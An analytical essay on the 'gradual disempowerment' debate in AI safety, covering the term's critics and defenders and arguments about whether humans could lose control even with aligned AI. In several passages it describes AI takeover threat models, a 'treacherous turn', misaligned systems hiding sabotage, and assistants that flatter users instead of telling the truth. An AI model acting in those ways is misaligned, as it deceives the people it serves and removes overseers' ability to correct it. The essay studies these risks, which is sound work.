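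This would be co-option as well as dilution. Krueger made it easier by counting advertising and money in politics as possible examples of gradual disempowerment, which he admitted leaves it unclear how far back the process goes. A campaigner against political advertising could reasonably say she was already working on gradual disempowerment without having to consider what happens when AI systems outperform people at everything.

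A commenter on Krueger's list called "capitalism" a "conflationary alliance term", meaning roughly that people can unite against it because each of them has something different in mind. He added that the valid criticisms of capitalism have trouble spreading because of the noise around them. "Disempowerment" could become the same kind of term, since almost nobody is in favour of it.

Another commenter under Ngo's post described two ways this could end. In the milder one, people concerned with present harms draw resources away from useful work on both disempowerment and extinction. In the worse one, a political party takes up the fight against disempowerment, which gives the other party a reason to oppose it. The first party then ties the issue to all its other causes (the commenter called this the "omnicause"), until its supporters can no longer do anything effective about AI in particular.

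Ngo believes that something like this has already happened to AI policy. In an August 2026 post on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote that a more principled field would have been less likely to side with the Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's supporters. He made the remark in passing and gave no evidence for it. If he is right, the field became partisan while most of its members were still talking about takeover, so avoiding the newer term would not have protected it. Krueger's point about governments, which he expects to worry the right more, may also make it harder for the issue to become associated with one party.

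So far, the people who promote gradual disempowerment have not dropped the older worry. The conference version of the paper has "existential risk" in its title. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper but warned that things could also go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically, especially if developers fail to align a superintelligent system on the first try. David Duvenaud, another co-author, has said that the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to defy people, is still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment is much less "shovel-ready" as a field. These are the early, sincere adopters whom Ngo exempted from his prediction, so their conduct is little evidence of how the campaigners and politicians who worry Wagner will behave.

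### Several threats under one name

An imprecise term is easier to misuse. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, listed "gradual disempowerment" among the widely used concepts he wished AI safety relied on less. He thinks it combines several threats with largely unrelated solutions, and that only some of these threats make sense.

Larsen starts from the claim that disempowerment does not require misaligned AI. If every AI system faithfully serves some person, each system competes on that person's behalf and gives them whatever surplus it produces. Larsen asks what could go wrong in such a world and finds three answers.

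- **Competition consumes the surplus.** War and rivalry use up everything the AI systems produce, and whatever copies itself most efficiently takes over space. The obvious remedy is an agreement to limit the competition.
- **The AI systems were not really serving people.** This is a failure of alignment, and the remedy is better alignment.
- **Competition destroys something that people need.** Industry might grow until it boils the oceans, for example, before anyone takes countermeasures. Here people would need limits on the damage, perhaps well before they had settled anything else.

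A policymaker who hears only the term "gradual disempowerment" can't tell which of these remedies to support. That makes it easier to choose one that suits existing plans and ignore the others.

A commenter who defended the term thought Larsen had missed its main point by assuming that each AI system acts for an individual person. Many systems will act for companies, ministries and other organisations, whose aims differ from those of their members. The commenter argued that the world is already full of influence-seeking organisations, and that AI could help them gain power over people even if training never produced the influence-seeking systems Christiano feared. Duvenaud similarly says that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, those representatives might not be able to solve collective problems in people's favour.

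The defence adds an important case to Larsen's list, in which the surplus exists but goes to an organisation that no longer needs people. Adding a case does not answer his complaint that the name covers several. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the idea more modestly, to examine how competition contributes to misalignment and power concentration. Used this way, the term cannot easily displace alignment, because alignment is one of the things it helps to explain. This use leaves open whether the term also identifies a distinct threat.

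Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk on LessWrong since the site's early years, thinks the word "disempowerment" favors particular remedies. He saw much the same dysfunction as Krueger, including corruption, coercion and failures of coordination, and also expected AI to make it worse. But he calls these "human safety problems". That name suggests learning why people behave dangerously and making them safer, whereas "gradual disempowerment" suggests keeping people in power.

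Dai illustrated the difference with Krueger's own example of a million-dollar button that might destroy the world. If AI systems were pressing such buttons, he wrote, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away the systems' power. When humans press them, those who warn of disempowerment recommend that humans keep their power.

Dai would prefer a long pause in AI development, during which people would try to make enough moral, philosophical and social progress to use power well, though he admits this is a long shot. The button is not a complete analogy, since the paper's goal is to preserve the influence of humanity as a whole, and most people never get to press it. But his point shows how supporters acting in good faith could lose sight of danger. They could spread power more evenly, count that as success, and leave many people free to build or misuse dangerous systems.

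### Whether a different name would help

Ngo at first planned to avoid the term "gradual disempowerment". He groups his own research under headings like "understanding intelligence" and "understanding power", and considered this more productive than building a movement around a class of threats. The co-author objected that "understanding power" names an area of study, while "gradual disempowerment" names something that might happen. Anyone who refuses to use the second name must either invent another or stop thinking about the process, which the co-author considered unhealthy. The co-author also found "understanding power" basically useless for bringing people together.

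The paper's authors were not trying to build a movement around their term. They organise wider work on these problems under the label "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", meaning the stable arrangements a society might settle into after machines match human abilities. The co-author noted that "gradual disempowerment" would often have been an easier brand.

Ngo praised them for this and conceded that avoiding the term altogether would be too strong. He would use it for the specific threat, but not as a headline for a group of people or ideas. He proposed something like "empowering humans" as the headline instead. He thought this could become a proper research field, address both takeover and gradual disempowerment, and be harder to capture.

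The last of these claims is doubtful. "Empowering humans" could describe a retraining scheme or a cheaper chatbot subscription, and companies already advertise their products in such language. The phrase also doesn't mention a threat. The new heading doesn't necessarily replace the old one, either. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a LessWrong post that uses the new heading, begins by calling gradual disempowerment one of the central failure modes of advanced AI.

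### What would test the prediction

Ngo gave no date and no measure of success, so almost no evidence could refute his prediction as stated. The prediction is about people who were not already convinced of takeover risk when they adopted the term. A fair test would follow such researchers and organisations and check whether their work is meant to help with systems far more capable than people.

The prediction would gain support if many of them said no but still relied on gradual disempowerment to call their work AI safety. An especially clear case would be a company that cut its research on controlling superhuman systems and pointed to its studies of jobs or deskilling as a replacement. The prediction would lose support if newcomers who arrived through gradual disempowerment went on to work on much stronger systems about as often as other newcomers.

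The comparison with other newcomers is essential because the field has already moved far from direct work on alignment. In *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) observed that much of the safety community does indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, policy and demonstrations. They did not call this a mistake. But given this existing shift, someone who finds few alignment researchers in 2028 could not simply attribute the shortage to the term "gradual disempowerment", which dates from 2025.

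If the co-author is right that company researchers have stronger reasons to ignore gradual disempowerment than to use it, these researchers should seldom mention it when they justify their work, and should mostly call it a distraction when they do. If Ngo is right, they will mention it more often and more favorably as it becomes respectable. The safety plans and research agendas that the companies publish over the next few years should show which prediction is more accurate.

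## Objections from AI ethics and the social sciences

Wagner feared that people who care mostly about present harms would take over the idea of gradual disempowerment. Many AI ethics researchers have the opposite complaint, that for years talk of future AI catastrophes has drawn attention away from their work.

### The distraction argument

In March 2023, three days after an open letter called for a six-month pause, four AI ethics researchers replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people were accumulating power. The researchers blamed this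 neglect on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority.

They also disagreed with the letter about who is responsible. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software look like the one acting, when the people who build and sell it should answer for what it does. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever AI brings. They saw the race to build larger systems as a series of profit-driven company decisions that regulation can change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and the people AI affects most to have a say, including gig workers, artists, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output.

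Some of the resentment concerns how others have treated AI ethics researchers, and Bristow and colleagues collected these grievances. One is that the existential risk field has been better at attracting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Another is that companies that punished employees for raising ethical problems now advertise their concern about runaway AI. Some critics suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", meaning that fairness has to wait until somebody deals with a speculative future risk.

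By 2026 Gebru was putting more weight on the law. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that the heads of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves in order to avoid liability under existing laws. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) connects the hype more directly to present harm, arguing that exaggerated claims encourage people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready, and to believe it when it is wrong. Improvements in AI have weakened the point about unreliable systems but not the point about liability, since a company can lobby against liability whether its product is weak or strong.

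Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises and tested them. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, and moving public debate and legislation towards future AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and more investment could also fund work on present problems. They also pointed out that academics, politicians and civil society groups had signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives.

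This answers the claim about investment well but is less convincing about executives, because a list of signatures doesn't show who has the most influence when a legislature drafts a liability law. One co-author also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. More importantly for gradual disempowerment, the paper defines existential risk mainly as extinction, so it did not test whether slower scenarios distract anyone.

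### A story that starts with present harms

The gradual version answers part of the complaint, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a powerful digital mind. Several of their examples are current: AI companies resist regulation, states compete over AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with chatbots. Early forms can also be studied directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on an assistant leaves someone with, for example, a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. It connects this to the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

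Some versions of the distraction argument do not apply to gradual disempowerment. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which is about robot rights, argues that concern for speculative future machines draws attention away from documented harms to people. Gradual disempowerment is itself a concern about harm to people.

The charge of deferred justice is harder to answer. If an app cuts a gig worker's pay without explanation, an ethics researcher would want to restore her pay and make the company explain itself. Someone who studies gradual disempowerment could record the case as a sign of declining human influence and do nothing for her. Kulveit and colleagues state in a footnote that they are not considering whether existing institutions are ethical or just. This limit is reasonable because their argument only has to show that things could get much worse, but it leaves out the main question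 for people whom those institutions already treat badly.

The gradual disempowerment account also conflicts with AI ethics over responsibility. In that account, a company automates because it would otherwise lose to a competitor that does. Gebru and colleagues would call this a decision made for profit. Both can be true, since competitive pressure can explain what a company does without excusing it. Still, an executive who wants to avoid blame could use the account to support the familiar excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

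Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, object to discussions of advanced AI that treat its social effects as the same for everyone. In their best case, AI gives everyone access to knowledge and essential services, wherever they live. In their worst case, it amplifies existing inequalities until marginalised people in the Global South are "functionally irrelevant" to global systems. Kulveit and colleagues use the same phrase for what might happen to humans in general as culture comes to run on machines. If some populations reach that point decades before others, people who look only at humanity as a whole could notice late.

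### The charge of borrowing

AI safety researchers now write about power, labour and institutions, which other fields have long studied. Critics could naturally object that these researchers do so without using those fields' methods and literature or involving the people affected, but it is hard to find published work that makes this objection to gradual disempowerment specifically. AI ethics critics still mostly dispute claims about extinction and superintelligence.

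Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closest when he writes that gradual scenarios use sociology, history and the other social sciences "only superficially". But he does not accuse anyone of taking credit, and he praises the scenarios for bringing social questions into the study of existential risk.

The complaint that "Gradual Disempowerment" fails to credit other fields is weak. Kulveit and colleagues cite political scientists on why citizens pay taxes and on how much discretion front-line officials have. They also quote at length from a paper on corporate capitalism published at AIES, and say that the problem calls for sociology and anthropology, among other fields. Similar ideas were also appearing elsewhere. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, drew on science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology,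 to argue that AI tends towards centralisation and control. The two works came out in the same month, so neither is likely to have borrowed from the other.

The objection is stronger on methods and people. "Gradual Disempowerment" has six authors, none of whom lists a social science department, and it reports no interviews or fieldwork. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a critique of AI research communities in general, asks who a piece of research affects and whose knowledge counts in it. One passage in "Gradual Disempowerment" shows why these questions matter. To illustrate relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues describe Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. They compare this to humanity's future but don't discuss it further. An Indigenous scholar could reasonably reply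 that these communities know a great deal about living under a state that does not need them, and about which forms of resistance worked.

AI ethics researchers face some of the same criticism from within their own field. *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (Mühlhoff, 2025) urges the field to ally itself with political economy, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which suggests that it has not yet done so enough.

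### What Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios are technologically deterministic. In its strong form, technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society changes in response. A weaker form accepts that society influences technology but treats technology as the stronger force. Jedlička sees determinism in Kasirzadeh's scenarios and in those of Kulveit and colleagues. Both extend present trends and assume that people's attitudes will stay much as they are, so every feedback loop makes the danger worse.

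Jedlička traces this partly to the theory behind both scenarios, which treats society as a set of interacting systems. Sociologists have long criticised that approach for neglecting conflict and deliberate collective action. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

*Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* cites Stilgoe and Cohen's argument that technological determinists see affected communities as eventual adopters of a technology, with no part in shaping it.

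Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. To see how they would work together, suppose a large insurer dismisses 2,000 claims handlers and announces that AI will do their work.

The first mechanism is interpretation. The insurer may really be cutting costs after a bad investment, but for Jedlička this matters less than whom the public blames. He relies on the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that what people believe about a situation has real consequences even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, claims handlers at other insurers who expect AI to take their jobs may act before it can.

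They then organise, and their union goes on strike and demands that a human decide every rejected claim. Jedlička points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced by earlier machines. His examples of resistance already under way include American screenwriters, whose union demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom try to get it back, so policyholders who resent an automated refusal might also support the strike.

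People whose incomes depend on AI, such as software suppliers and investors, also organise to campaign against the rule. Jedlička imagines them becoming a political bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by groups that have lost work or autonomy.

Suppose the strikers win. Insurers redesign their software so that AI prepares each claim and a person decides it, and colleges keep training claims handlers. Ten years later, removing the people would be expensive even if AI made better decisions. Social scientists call this lock-in. Jedlička compares it to the width of British railway tracks, which Parliament settled in 1846 after a long fight within the industry.

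Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge in how much they automate because their laws and institutions differ so much. For example, insurers might automate everything in a country with weak unions but not in one where unions are stronger.

Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI itself. This could happen before any technical breakthrough, because people would be reacting to what they expect. Predicting runaway AI might even provoke the resistance that prevents it.

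### Whether resistance would work

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it. They argue that this could become harder as people lose influence, because strikes and protests lose their force. For example, once AI can handle claims, an insurer can wait out a strike by its claims staff. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

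They answer the point about divergence by arguing that competition could leave people with the least power in the most powerful economies. They support this with earlier work by Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. Jedlička cites the same work to define the determinism he criticises.

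These replies make late resistance look weak, but they do not show that early resistance would fail. In the example, the union strikes while the insurer still needs claims handlers, and the rule it wins could outlast its leverage. This is the most important of Jedlička's points to survive, and it exposes an imbalance in the original paper. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to act in advance, as when firms and students stop investing in skills that AI may replace, so they should also expect some workers to resist in advance. They discuss regulation, taxes and changing norms, but mostly as proposals, and their forecast includes hardly any resistance.

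The point about divergence is partly right. Competition would erase the differences between countries only if automating everything brought a large enough advantage and other countries could not offset it with treaties or trade rules. Nobody on either side has measured this.

Jedlička's conclusion that gradual scenarios are unlikely is harder to support. People have often resisted new machines, but history does not show that they usually win. He admits that the direct effects of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, were often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that avoiding earlier technological traps does not guarantee safety from AI smarter than people. Gradual disempowerment could proceed as described for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He gives no probabilities and says that his framework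 widens the range of scenarios but is not a complete predictive model.

So his critique is most useful as an account of what could decide the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues have no reason to reject that account, since they believe people can still intervene. Their warning would succeed if it provoked enough resistance to stop the process.

### What the critics would need to see

Gebru and colleagues would probably not accept the whole gradual disempowerment framing, because it depends on a forecast about AI's abilities that they distrust. They could still agree on policy with people worried about disempowerment if those people supported enforceable duties for AI companies now, including liability under existing laws. This support would be most convincing where companies were offering voluntary commitments instead.

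Critics from AI ethics and the social sciences would want affected people to help decide what researchers study. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share of output, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Claims handlers might instead want to measure how often they can overrule an AI system without being punished. Lechuga López and Lara's objection is a reason to report separate figures for different countries and groups, so that a stable average does not hide people who have already lost their influence.

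Jedlička asks for scenarios that branch, with clear conditions for when each social mechanism becomes decisive. For example, researchers could study how much of a job employers have to automate before a strike stops hurting them. Past strikes against automation could provide evidence. To meet his objection, labour historians and sociologists would have to help design the study.

Some critics on the left are already close to accepting the gradual disempowerment argument. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies have so much power over the human future. A reader who shares that concern could accept most of the argument, but would probably object to any version that excused those companies on the grounds that competition left them no choice.

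## What the framing adds to existing concerns about power, labour and institutions

If gradual disempowerment is only a new name for old concerns about power, labour and institutions, the charge that it dilutes alignment is stronger. One way to judge that charge is to set those concerns aside and see what the framing adds.

Writers often mix existing concerns with what the new framing adds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, treats people losing economic leverage and AI owners gaining political power as one process in a passage on economic disempowerment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that aligning AI requires first aligning the economy with human wellbeing and the environment, because developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth. A reader could accept both arguments without believing that AI systems,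 rather than their owners, will end up with power.

Four outcomes are easy to confuse.

- **Ordinary institutional harm.** An institution treats people badly, but they still have the means to change it.
- **Power concentration.** A few people end up with most of the power.
- **Misaligned drift.** AI systems do not do quite what anyone wants, and people lose influence to them even though the systems never seek power.
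- **Disempowerment despite alignment.** Every AI system does what its developers want, and all humans lose influence anyway, including the rich and those in office.

### A state that stops living on wages

A state that replaces taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits could end up with any of the four. Suppose that over twenty years the share of its revenue from taxes on wages falls from 70% to 5%, the share from taxes on AI profits rises to 80%, and the government starts paying an income to people who have lost their jobs.

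In the early years, officials use AI to check who qualifies. They wrongly reject 40,000 families, and appeals take a year. This is ordinary institutional harm. Most voters still work and civil servants still run the system, so the government loses the next election and its successor fixes the problem.

Fifteen years in, the government lets schools decline and cuts the payments, while the president and the owners of four AI companies decide what to do with the surplus. This is power concentration, and the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues cite are a real precedent for it, since they can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. Their rulers are still human and still in charge, so the precedent supports the claim that a state can stop serving its citizens, but not the claim that its rulers will lose power too.

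Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much, even for the citizens. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that it comes from being able to strike, rebel or stop working. On his view, the citizens in this example lose their power when AI can do their jobs and stop their protests, whatever the government taxes.

Now suppose the president and the owners leave the budget to AI systems. These systems have learned to produce growth figures that officials can check, which are not quite what the president wants. Each year more money goes to data centres, and nobody can tell what most of the spending is for. In this case of misaligned drift, the president loses influence along with everyone else.

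People could lose power even if AI systems are aligned and do exactly what a country's finance ministry asks. If the ministry asks them to keep the country ahead of its rivals, the best way to do that could be to spend nearly everything on more AI. A president who wanted to spend more on people would let the rivals pull ahead, so her party would replace her with someone who wouldn't. Her successor would have to sign the same AI-heavy budgets or give up the office.

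The claim goes beyond an ordinary argument about inequality when even the president and the owners lose control. As long as somebody has the power, other people could in principle take it back through elections, taxes or competition law. Once nobody does, taking the companies away from their owners would not give anyone control of the budget. Misaligned drift also leads to this loss of control, but as a failure of alignment it is already familiar to people who work on alignment. Only disempowerment despite alignment would be new both to them and to people who worry about inequality.

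### Why Davidson thinks the rulers would keep control

Tom Davidson doubts that the president would lose control if the AI systems were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or end in power concentration.

Davidson's economic argument is that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems earn nothing, their human owners get everything they produce. If the systems earn wages, people can keep making copies until competition drives those wages down to the cost of running a copy, which leaves the systems nothing to save. If AI wages stay above that cost, governments can tax them at more than half and give people the money. Competition doesn't push anyone to let AI own property, either, because an owner can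 leave a system to make money unsupervised and still keep the profit. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, so he expects great inequality, but no fall in the share of wealth that humans own as a whole.

He expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but people would still dominate demand because they would have the money. Some would fall for content that harms them, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

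Davidson agrees that a government that no longer needs workers may neglect them, but he finds it hard to see, concretely, how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies, such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would end up powerless. If alignment were solved, truthful, superintelligent assistants could warn these people that they were about to lose everything, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. He also argues that people would not necessarily lose out if AI made the decisions. Well-aligned AI might govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, so refusing to hand over to it could be a grave mistake.

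Davidson guesses, without a model, that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Even if he is right, it may still deserve attention, because those other risks are very large. A co-author of the paper similarly argued that Davidson had asked whether the threat was as plausible as the others when he should have asked whether it was plausible enough to consider. Davidson thought this was fair and qualified his summary.

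He does credit the paper with describing a new route to power concentration. Elites can let competition and cultural change run their course while everyone else loses influence, without anyone having to plan a coup. So even on his view, the framing adds a new cause to the familiar worry about power, though not a new outcome.

### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit replied in the comments, also in rough form, that owning capital protects people less than it seems to. Holding a representative slice of an economy is difficult while technology is transforming it, and both property rights and redistribution depend on the state to enforce them. An organisation can also collect income in someone's name without giving them any say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can no longer decide how to use the money, as he could when its predecessors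 collected customs in about the 13th century.

Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. Another co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good reason for ordinary citizens to worry, but a weaker one for the president and the company owners, who have much more influence over whether the state respects their property. The argument therefore mostly supports concerns about power concentration.

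Kulveit's point about culture is stronger. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also affects the demand that Davidson relies on. Kulveit gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that he believes influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his power.

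A commenter found some hope in a comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, partly because few equally witty writers took its side. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so groups that favour human control might fund only 1% of what AI produces and still make their content about as engaging as the rest.

Kulveit denied that dozens of people really control governments and large companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. If a government's AI is aligned to the government as a whole, nobody directs it, and officials end up approving whatever it decides. If it is aligned to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials would not notice that they were approving whatever the AI decided and change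 its goals. He also asked why an AI aligned to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. One possible answer is that institutions often reward something other than their official purposes. A finance ministry that promotes officials for raising revenue would probably judge its AI by revenue too.

Kulveit also compared future leaders to the British monarch, in whose name people still do many things that the monarch does not decide. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with such examples in mind, which looks more like a takeover. Duvenaud chose a better comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned all the land and had all the political connections,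 but they mostly missed out on the new wealth, which went to other people. Like the oil states, the aristocrats show how some humans can lose power to others, but there is no historical case in which all humans lost power.

### What "solving alignment" means

Above all, Kulveit thought the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. He calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. On this definition, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment and without ending in power concentration. He agrees that it depends on misalignment if "aligned" means something much more ambitious, such as doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

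Davidson still disagreed after this clarification, so the dispute is not just about terminology. He later confirmed that if gradual disempowerment were a worry only where AI is aligned in Kulveit's sense, he would be much less worried about it than about power-seeking AI.

However, Davidson's arguments rely on assistants that tell people the truth and protect their long-term interests, which Kulveit's definition does not require. A system that flatters customers to keep them subscribed may be doing what its developer wants. Kulveit's claim is most plausible where a system obeys its developer without faithfully representing the people who depend on it.

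A co-author tried to show that leaders could lose power even when good alignment methods exist. A ruler might accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases, and others would have to make similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought this scenario involved misalignment, because the ruler could have handed over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, but said his main objection was that he expects safer AI to perform much worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. That is a serious worry, but in raising it he concedes much of Davidson's point, because the AI that people actually use would be misaligned.

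### Davidson's own best version of the threat

Davidson then built the strongest version he could. It assumes about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The AI systems are persistently misaligned but don't seek power, and whoever uses them gains a big advantage.

People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. They decide that AI has rights, that it may as well spend some resources on its own projects, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. They choose assistants that play down the problem and treat warnings as attacks on their status. The people who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own goals.

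Leaders fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them and they don't expect to die. They also can't verify one another's AI. To check whether a rival's system will keep a treaty, a country would need its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival won't allow that because it can't verify the inspecting AI either.

Davidson found this coherent but still unlikely, partly because the misalignment would have to last for years while millions of superintelligent systems could be working to remove it. He expects those systems either to be aligned well enough to make progress, which would help them make more, or to be misaligned enough to hold the work back. If they hide their sabotage, the threat is again power-seeking AI. He leaves some room for a middle case in which the systems don't care about the work but don't obstruct it.

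Davidson also tried to tell the story with alignment solved. In this version, companies know how to make AI truthful but don't sell it, because truthful AI would make them look bad and both customers and governments prefer flattery. A company might also deceive itself about what it is selling, leaving its own leaders with no truthful AI to warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he did not rate the threat highly. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and their employees would have strong reasons to want an honest version for themselves.

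### Whether aligned advisers would warn people in time

Davidson's version with alignment solved works only if the people in charge lack honest advice or ignore it. In the LessWrong discussion of the original paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that neither is likely. If developers can align AI to individual people, he expects those people to ask it what different ways of running a company or a country would lead to, and to reject any that it predicts would cost humans all their power. Self-interest would be enough, because shareholders and board members want to keep their own power and would vote accordingly.

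Greenblatt also relied on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use to gain influence, and so keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, asked for a concrete story in which AI systems end up with the power instead of shareholders or a dictator. For example, he asked what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

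Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, was torn. He suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez, for example, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Byrnes also doubts that AI would have stopped American officials from banning Covid tests early in the pandemic, because a junior official would have asked it for the standard procedure and a senior one would have asked how to avoid embarrassment. Developers could build AI that pushes people towards wiser choices, but then people would no longer really be in control.

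Kulveit asked who would consult these advisers. He imagined an AI that tells a citizen that only massive government reform can prevent disempowerment, then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead.

Krueger replied with a thought experiment about competition between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Krueger expects it to be team A, with no people in charge.

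Greenblatt answered that team B's AI could compete just as hard and still leave people the final say over how to use what it won. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes only about 1% of economic output. He also considered a case where alignment is not yet solved and team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If team B spends a month on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If that month has a 1/2 chance of solving alignment, team B wins with aligned AI only 1/6 of the time, compared with about half the time if alignment were already solved. Greenblatt counted this case as a failure of alignment, not as gradual disempowerment.

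He did not think this should reassure ordinary people, since most could lose their jobs and influence while a few kept control. If he is right, power concentration is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. His argument is weaker where nearly everyone has to act. Byrnes pointed out that if half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

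Mowshowitz accepts that asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work, but only as a fallback. By the time people ask, they may already have done something irreversible, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone. He also expects many owners to deliberately free their AI systems, because a system that doesn't wait for human approval gets more done. If he is right, Davidson's assumption that humans will own the AI systems fails even if nobody loses control of them by accident.

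### Whether alignment stays solved

Greenblatt thought he and Krueger disagreed mainly about how much extra work alignment takes. If the work only has to be done once, the president in the tax example can do it early and keep control. But if every new generation of AI needs the same extra work, a rival that skips it gains ground every year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats alignment as something that needs continuing maintenance. In its model, a given amount of human oversight keeps AI aligned only up to a limit, beyond which alignment decays unless institutions improve people's ability to steer. Without shared ways to verify what AI does and proper liability for harm, the model's market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively and human control disappears.

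*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that sometimes fail and need people to restore them. If people restore the aligned ones first, being aligned helps a system survive. This advantage shrinks when AI can restore itself, or when there are so many systems that people can't look after them all. Even if alignment persists, it may not be enough to sustain the human population.

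Models like these show what follows from their assumptions, and nobody knows yet whether the assumptions will hold. But they suggest that AI could become less aligned because it depends less on people, a link that the familiar concerns leave out. Arguments about inequality give no reason to expect this, and a developer who tests a system only before release could miss it. This link is a better candidate for what the framing adds than the idea that people could be disempowered even if AI is aligned, which is coherent but has little evidence.

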